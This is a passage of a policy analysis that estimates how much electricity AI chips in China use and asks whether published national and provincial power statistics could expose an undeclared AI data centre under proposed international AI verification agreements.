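| All 2.8 million H100-equivalents at 1.3 kW | 3.6 GW | 32 TWh |
| Only the 1.8 million in China | 2.4 GW | 21 TWh |
| Chinese chips at 2.6 kW per H100-equivalent | 3.5 GW | 31 TWh |
| H20s at their own power (0.74 kW each with the server) | 4.4 GW | 38 TWh |
| Cooling added, at a PUE of 1.25 to 1.48 | 5.4–6.4 GW | 48–56 TWh |
| The same, with chips drawing half their full power on average | 2.7–3.2 GW | 24–28 TWh |

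The PUE of 1.48 is Ye's average for Chinese data centres. A smaller correction in the other direction would take about 0.2 GW off the total before cooling, because many of the smuggled chips are Nvidia's newer B200s, which do about 2.5 times the work of an H100 for less than twice the power. The simple figure of 3.6 GW falls between the last two rows only because its errors partly cancel.

### Separating AI from other computing

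The AI chips in China therefore probably draw between 2.7 and 6.4 GW, which is a fifth to a half of the 12.2 GW that internet data services draw. This comparison assumes that all the chips are in that category, but it excludes those in telecom companies, universities and government offices, which lowers AI's share. The chip counts date from early 2026, and companies have installed more since.

Demand for AI is an obvious reason for the category to have grown by 40.8 per cent in a year, but it may not explain all of the growth. To use the additional 3.5 GW, at Horinger's ratio and a PUE of 1.25, Chinese companies would have needed to start up about 1.1 million H100-equivalents of domestic chips. That is more than ChinaTalk's estimate of 904,000 for all the domestic chips ever sold. Unless the chip counts are too low, some of the growth must have come from elsewhere, for example ordinary cloud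 computing, firms that changed category, or older and smuggled chips that were used more heavily than before. The published series can't be used to tell which of these explanations is right.

Large AI buildings are recognizable from outside by their cooling equipment, as at Horinger, but a cloud company may run AI and ordinary servers in the same hall behind the same meter. Wang and colleagues describe software that identifies data centres by their steady, round-the-clock power use, and report accuracy of more than 85 to 90 per cent in telling them from other buildings. Telling AI servers from other servers is harder because both run day and night. The researchers propose that every site register its rated computing power, number of racks and type of cooling, and that the grid companies link each record to the site's meter. China's two large grid companies could do this more easily than the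 many utilities in the United States or Europe, but the researchers write that China has put few such schemes into practice so far.

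## How large a hidden AI data centre the published totals could miss

Several proposals for international agreements on AI would use electricity data to look for undeclared data centres. Most of the researchers behind them have in mind the records of individual customers, which are not public. The NEA publishes much coarser figures, which could at best set an upper limit on how much undeclared computing China might be running.

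### What the proposals would monitor

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists energy monitoring as one of ten ways to detect a violation, and one of the few that don't need the suspected country's permission. A government would either obtain another country's grid data by spying or use devices that measure activity on the grid. It could then estimate from a site's energy use how many calculations the site had performed. According to the paper, measurements this coarse may reveal only large violations. As a precedent, it cites economists who used the gap between China's reported GDP growth and its energy use to argue that Beijing exaggerated growth.

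That precedent is of limited use here. The economists treated energy as the reliable figure and GDP as the doubtful one, and in the best-known case, from the late 1990s, the energy figure turned out to be wrong. Someone looking for a hidden AI data centre would be testing the electricity figure itself and would need independent data to compare it with.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest monitoring power grids and off-grid generation for large loads. They estimate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 MW. They prefer tracking chips to looking for buildings, partly because developers are learning to train one model across several sites, which makes smaller sites matter. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and they consider that too little to reveal the site. Chips also become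 about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year, so the same amount of computing draws less power and becomes harder to detect.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and gather AI chips into monitored buildings. Scher and colleagues describe electricity data as "generally less sensitive" than other intelligence, and so easier to share with foreign inspectors, who would visit any site that used an unusual amount of power. They rate power monitoring as very useful to those inspectors for clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, but give it no rating for clusters of 1,000 or fewer.

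The proposed treaty would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete a run of that size in 11.7 days, so enforcing the treaty would require finding clusters that small. At 1.3 kilowatts a chip, the run would use about 365 megawatt-hours, as much electricity as China uses in a little over a second.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, five of which include power monitoring. This means searching a utility's records for customers whose electricity use is high and constant, day and night. The method requires the utility's cooperation, so it is limited against a state that does not want the search to succeed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025), one of the other three, relies instead on inspections, information from suppliers, satellite images and open sources to find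 undeclared clusters.

Even with power records, a search would flag many sites that aren't data centres. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW. A utility would notice that load, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospitals draw that much too. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore recommend combining power records with satellite images, since a building that looks ordinary from above may still use a suspicious amount of electricity. They also think an operator trying to hide a site could defeat power monitoring at any scale.

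A 10 MW site would be almost invisible in the published totals. It would use 0.088 TWh in a year, and the NEA reports its annual total to the nearest 0.1 TWh. Even with honest reporting and accurate meters, opening the site would change the total by 0.1 TWh or not at all.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that to show something is not happening, a verifier often has to search exhaustively for all the ways it could happen. A national electricity total looks like a shortcut because it is meant to cover every user in the country, and a verifier can read it without anyone's permission.

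### The upper limit

All the electricity a country uses goes to its declared AI sites, its ordinary users or any hidden AI sites. The hidden part is therefore:

hidden load = (true total − published total) + (published total − declared AI − ordinary use)

The first bracket is the error in the total. The second is recorded electricity that neither the declared AI sites nor the ordinary users account for, so it must be counted under another heading. Nobody knows either quantity exactly, but adding the highest plausible value of each gives an upper limit on the hidden load.

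Suppose a country reports using 1,000 TWh of electricity in a year, including 20 TWh for AI, and the total might be up to 5 TWh too low. Analysts estimate from factory output and population that all other users need between 970 and 985 TWh. That leaves at most 10 TWh of the recorded electricity unexplained. With the 5 TWh that might be missing from the total, the hidden load could be at most 15 TWh a year, a constant draw of 1.7 GW.

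Power accounting, as Scher and Thiergart call it, works best on a single building. Inspectors compare the power a declared data centre draws with the power its declared chips should draw. This is difficult where a building mixes old chips with new ones, or AI servers with ordinary ones. If the comparison were accurate to within 3 per cent at a 130 MW site, any undeclared chips there would draw less than 4 MW, the equivalent of about 3,000 H100s. A national total may have a much smaller percentage error that is still large enough to hide millions of chips.

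### What an error of half a per cent would hide

China used 10,368.2 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of 1,184 GW. According to the Hangzhou municipal government's *China's total power use exceeds 10 trillion kWh in 2025* (2026), that is more than twice what the United States uses, and more than the European Union, Russia, India and Japan use together. The table compares some AI loads with possible errors in that total.

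| Quantity | TWh a year | Constant draw | Share of 2025 consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 H100s | 0.05 | 6 MW | 0.0005% |
| 100,000 H100s | 1.1 | 130 MW | 0.01% |
| Data centre of 1 GW | 8.76 | 1 GW | 0.08% |
| The NEA's apparent change to its 2024 total | 22 | 2.5 GW | 0.2% |
| Error of 0.5% | 52 | 5.9 GW | 0.5% |
| Error of 1.35%, the size of the CEC's 2014 revision | 140 | 16 GW | 1.35% |
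| Generation minus consumption, 2025 | 207 | 24 GW | 2.0% |

The H100 figures are for American chips and leave out cooling. At the ratio estimated for Horinger, Huawei chips with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would draw about 260 MW, which is still only 0.02 per cent of China's electricity consumption.

The last row compares two official totals for 2025. The National Bureau of Statistics' annual communiqué, *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2026), puts generation at 10,575.25 TWh. The two totals should nearly agree, as they did in 2013, but they are 2 per cent apart. Net exports explain a little of the gap, and most of the rest is probably a difference in what the two agencies count.

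A badly hidden data centre would also leave recorded generation higher than recorded consumption. But the published growth rates for both imply that the gap was already between 207 and 226 TWh in 2024, so it did not widen in 2025. A constant difference in definitions would produce this pattern. A constant hidden load would too, although it would be strange for an AI programme not to grow in 2025.

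The second bracket, electricity recorded under other headings, is at least as large as the likely error. Global Neighbours' *AI Boom Puts Pressure on China's Power Grid*, a reprinted Caixin article, gives S&P Global's estimate that all Chinese data centres used 140 TWh in 2024 and would use about 20 per cent more each year until 2030, which makes 168 TWh for 2025. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* puts data centres at 1.68 per cent of national consumption, or 174 TWh on the 2025 total. The official category for internet data services used about 78 TWh that year. On these estimates, 90 to 96 TWh of ordinary data-centre use, an average draw of 10 to 11 GW, was recorded under other headings without anyone trying to hide it.

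If the published total is off by 0.5 per cent, it could miss 16 GW of undeclared AI load. The upper limit is higher than that, because a hidden site could also sit among factories or offices. Allowing for cooling, 16 GW would power about 10 million H100s, which is half of all the AI chips Epoch AI has counted in the world and more than five times the number ChinaTalk estimates are in China.

Counting chips limits the size of a hidden data centre about four times more tightly than the published totals do. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. If those 1.12 million were all H100s in one secret programme, they would draw about 1.8 GW with cooling. Adding 1.3 million smuggled chips, the top of ChinaTalk's range, brings the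 total to 4 GW. Most of these chips surely belong to ordinary companies, so fewer would be available for a secret programme.

### Ordinary changes from month to month

A newly opened undeclared site should add to the growth in consumption, and growth is easier to observe than an error in the level. But consumption also changes for other reasons. Households used 108.1 TWh in October 2026, 6.4 per cent less than a year earlier, according to the NEA. The 7.4 TWh drop is equivalent to a constant draw of about 10 GW over the month. The NEA attributes it to lower use of air conditioning, because October 2025 was abnormally hot across eastern and central China and October 2026 was not.

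The figures were correct in both years. An analyst with temperature records could estimate the effect of the heat and remove it, but if the estimate were off by a tenth, the remaining error would be as large as the consumption of a 1 GW data centre. The published growth rates are also too coarse to identify a new site of that size, because the NEA rounds them to a tenth of a per cent. In October 2026 the site would have used 0.74 TWh, or 0.09 per cent of the previous October's total.

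### One province

The same site is a much larger share of a single province's consumption. Global Neighbours compares one forecast of what China's data centres will use in 2035, 400 TWh, with the entire consumption of Sichuan, a western province with a cluster of data centres around Chengdu. On that basis, a 1 GW site would use 2.2 per cent of Sichuan's total, 26 times its share of the national figure. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would use 0.3 per cent. An error of 0.5 per cent in the provincial total would equal only 0.23 GW. Tibet used 13.5 TWh in 2023, so a 1 GW site there would raise its consumption by two-thirds.

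Checking each province separately is therefore the most promising use of the published totals, but it can produce false alarms. An analyst who did not know where to look would have to test all 31 mainland provinces and regions. If one in ten strays from its forecast by 2 per cent in a normal year, about three would look suspicious every year even if none had a hidden site.

Declared data centres are also growing fastest in the western provinces. According to Dialogue Earth, a 2022 programme steers computing work to provinces such as Guizhou because of their cool climate and plentiful renewable power. Internet data services in Guizhou are already growing so fast that one more site would hardly stand out.

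### Whether the coal error carries over

The 2015 revision indicated that China's coal figures had been up to 14 per cent too low. If the 2025 electricity total could be too low by the same percentage, the error would be 1,452 TWh, a constant draw of 166 GW. The totals would then be useless for setting an upper limit on hidden AI electricity use.

The 2015 revision is evidence against the inference, since it seems to have raised the electricity total by little more than 1 per cent. Grid companies had metered the small firms whose coal use the NBS had missed.

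If China had used another 1,452 TWh in 2025, nearly all of it would have had to come from thermal power stations. By the NBS's figures for output and capacity, nuclear plants ran for about 90 per cent of the year, so they could have generated almost nothing more, and wind and solar output depends on the weather. Thermal stations would have had to produce 23 per cent more than the 6,327 TWh the NBS recorded, burning about 630 million more tonnes of coal. China's coal statistics did once omit about that much coal, but little of it had gone to power stations.

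Small revisions also do not prove that the electricity total is nearly perfect. A census corrects what honest statisticians missed, but it would not correct what the government had decided to leave out, so revisions of 0.2 or 1.35 per cent measure only honest error. How far the published totals can be trusted as a limit on the size of a hidden AI data centre therefore depends on who is hiding it, and from whom.

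### A site hidden from an honest government

A company or local government might run a large AI site without Beijing's knowledge. In that case, the national totals would still be good-faith estimates, and the size of past revisions would be a fair guide to their error. The site's electricity would probably already be in the total, under whatever category the grid company had assigned the customer.

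China's Bitcoin mines are the closest precedent, and they suggest that the published totals would not reveal a hidden data centre. Mines drawing perhaps 2 to 4 GW have operated for years after the ban without anyone discovering them from consumption figures. American mines were hard to count even though they were legal. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the EIA has identified 137 cryptocurrency-mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW and some as large as 500 MW. At full power they would use 90 TWh a year, or nearly 2 per cent of American consumption, assuming the United States uses just under half as much electricity as China. The national total included that electricity, but the statistics did not list it separately, so the EIA had to identify the sites individually.

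An honest government has much better tools for finding hidden data centres than published totals. It can order grid companies to hand over customer records, compel firms to report their chips, and send inspectors. Scher and colleagues treat finding clusters at home and convincing foreigners that none remain as separate problems. For the domestic search, they rate power monitoring as only somewhat useful, even for clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and rank mandatory reporting, sales records and inspections above it. Presumably a government that can demand chip sellers' invoices has little need to infer where the chips are from electricity use.

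Foreign governments would have to rely on Beijing's search, and the published totals would not help them judge how thorough it had been.

### A site counted under another heading

The government might know about a site and record all of its electricity, but under a heading that doesn't reveal its purpose. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because a ministry's or university's AI cluster already falls outside the internet data services heading. The site would cause no error in the total, so the size of data centre that could be hidden this way would depend on the second bracket, the electricity that other headings could absorb.

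The site would be easier to spot under some headings than others. The table uses the NEA's figures to show how much a 1 GW site running from January to October 2026 (7.3 TWh) would add to each.

| Heading | Use, January–October 2026 | 1 GW as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Internet data services | 89.2 TWh | 8.2% |
| Charging and battery swapping for electric vehicles | 150.0 TWh | 4.9% |
| High-tech and equipment manufacturing | 1,072.9 TWh | 0.7% |
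| All services | 1,782.3 TWh | 0.4% |
| All industry | 5,637.2 TWh | 0.1% |

An extra 8 per cent in internet data services would be noticeable in a normal year, but perhaps not in a year when the category grew by 40.8 per cent. An extra 0.7 per cent in high-tech manufacturing, which grew by 8.5 per cent, would look like slightly stronger factory growth.

Analysts can do better where a heading covers a single physical product, because they can compare electricity use with output. China smelted 45.0 million tonnes of aluminium in 2025, according to the NBS's communiqué, and a tonne typically takes about 13,500 kilowatt-hours, so the smelters should have used around 608 TWh. A 1 GW data centre counted among them would raise the apparent electricity use per tonne by 1.4 per cent. The NBS reported that the energy used per tonne of aluminium fell by 0.9 per cent that year, so a rise of that size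 would stand out, provided that the electricity and efficiency figures came from separate returns. Scher and colleagues would instead send inspectors to every aluminium smelter. The comparison does not work for most headings in the table, because they have no single product.

China's unlicensed steel furnaces are the most informative precedent. They probably drew several gigawatts, most of it recorded in the totals. Analysts follow steel closely, yet nobody noticed that the electricity used did not match the recorded steel output.

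### Totals that the government falsifies

If Beijing deliberately left a site out of the totals, past revisions would no longer indicate the likely size of the error, because the government would have chosen what to omit. Analysts could then detect the site from the published figures only if those figures were inconsistent with each other or with an outside measurement.

There is no known case of this. The nearest comparison is the unannounced change to the carbon-intensity measure, which Myllyvirta detected from fuel figures that the NBS still published. But that discrepancy was about a hundred times the carbon dioxide that would come from burning coal to power a 1 GW data centre.

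The best argument for trusting the figures is that a false one has to agree with many others. Growth rates make hiding a data centre harder, because officials would have to leave out its electricity every month, and leave out more each time the site expanded. If they stopped, the missing consumption would show up as a sudden jump.

The published figures are also physically linked, so an outsider can check whether they are consistent. In its communiqué the NBS published together the generation and capacity of each kind of power station, the change in coal use, the coal burned per kilowatt-hour and the output of the main heavy industries. Thermal generation fell by 0.7 per cent in 2025 and the coal needed per kilowatt-hour did not change, so power stations must have burned about 0.7 per cent less coal. Total coal use rose by 0.1 per cent, so other users must have burned more. Steel output fell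 by 4.4 per cent and cement by 6.9 per cent, so the increase most likely came from the chemical industry, where output of fertilizer rose by 7.1 per cent and ethylene by 6.4 per cent. The figures are therefore compatible, but only just. Some other evidence, such as foreign customs records and satellite images of power stations and cooling towers, is outside Beijing's control.

These checks are better at detecting larger false entries. To supply a hidden 1 GW site, China's thermal power stations would have had to run an average of six extra hours in 2025, on top of about 4,200. The coal needed would have been less than 0.1 per cent of what China mined and imported. A 1 per cent discrepancy in the coal accounts would be unsurprising given their past revisions, and that much coal could fuel 14 such sites.

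A hidden load of 50 GW would use 438 TWh a year, more than Sichuan does. If it ran on coal, it would need 7 per cent more thermal generation and about 190 million tonnes of coal a year. To conceal it, officials would have to falsify the power stations' running hours, the coal balance and at least one province's accounts, and keep a large number of engineers and statisticians quiet. Somewhere between 1 GW and 50 GW, the accounts would become visibly inconsistent. Generation and consumption have differed by about 24 GW for at least two years without causing public alarm, so this probably happens above 20 GW.
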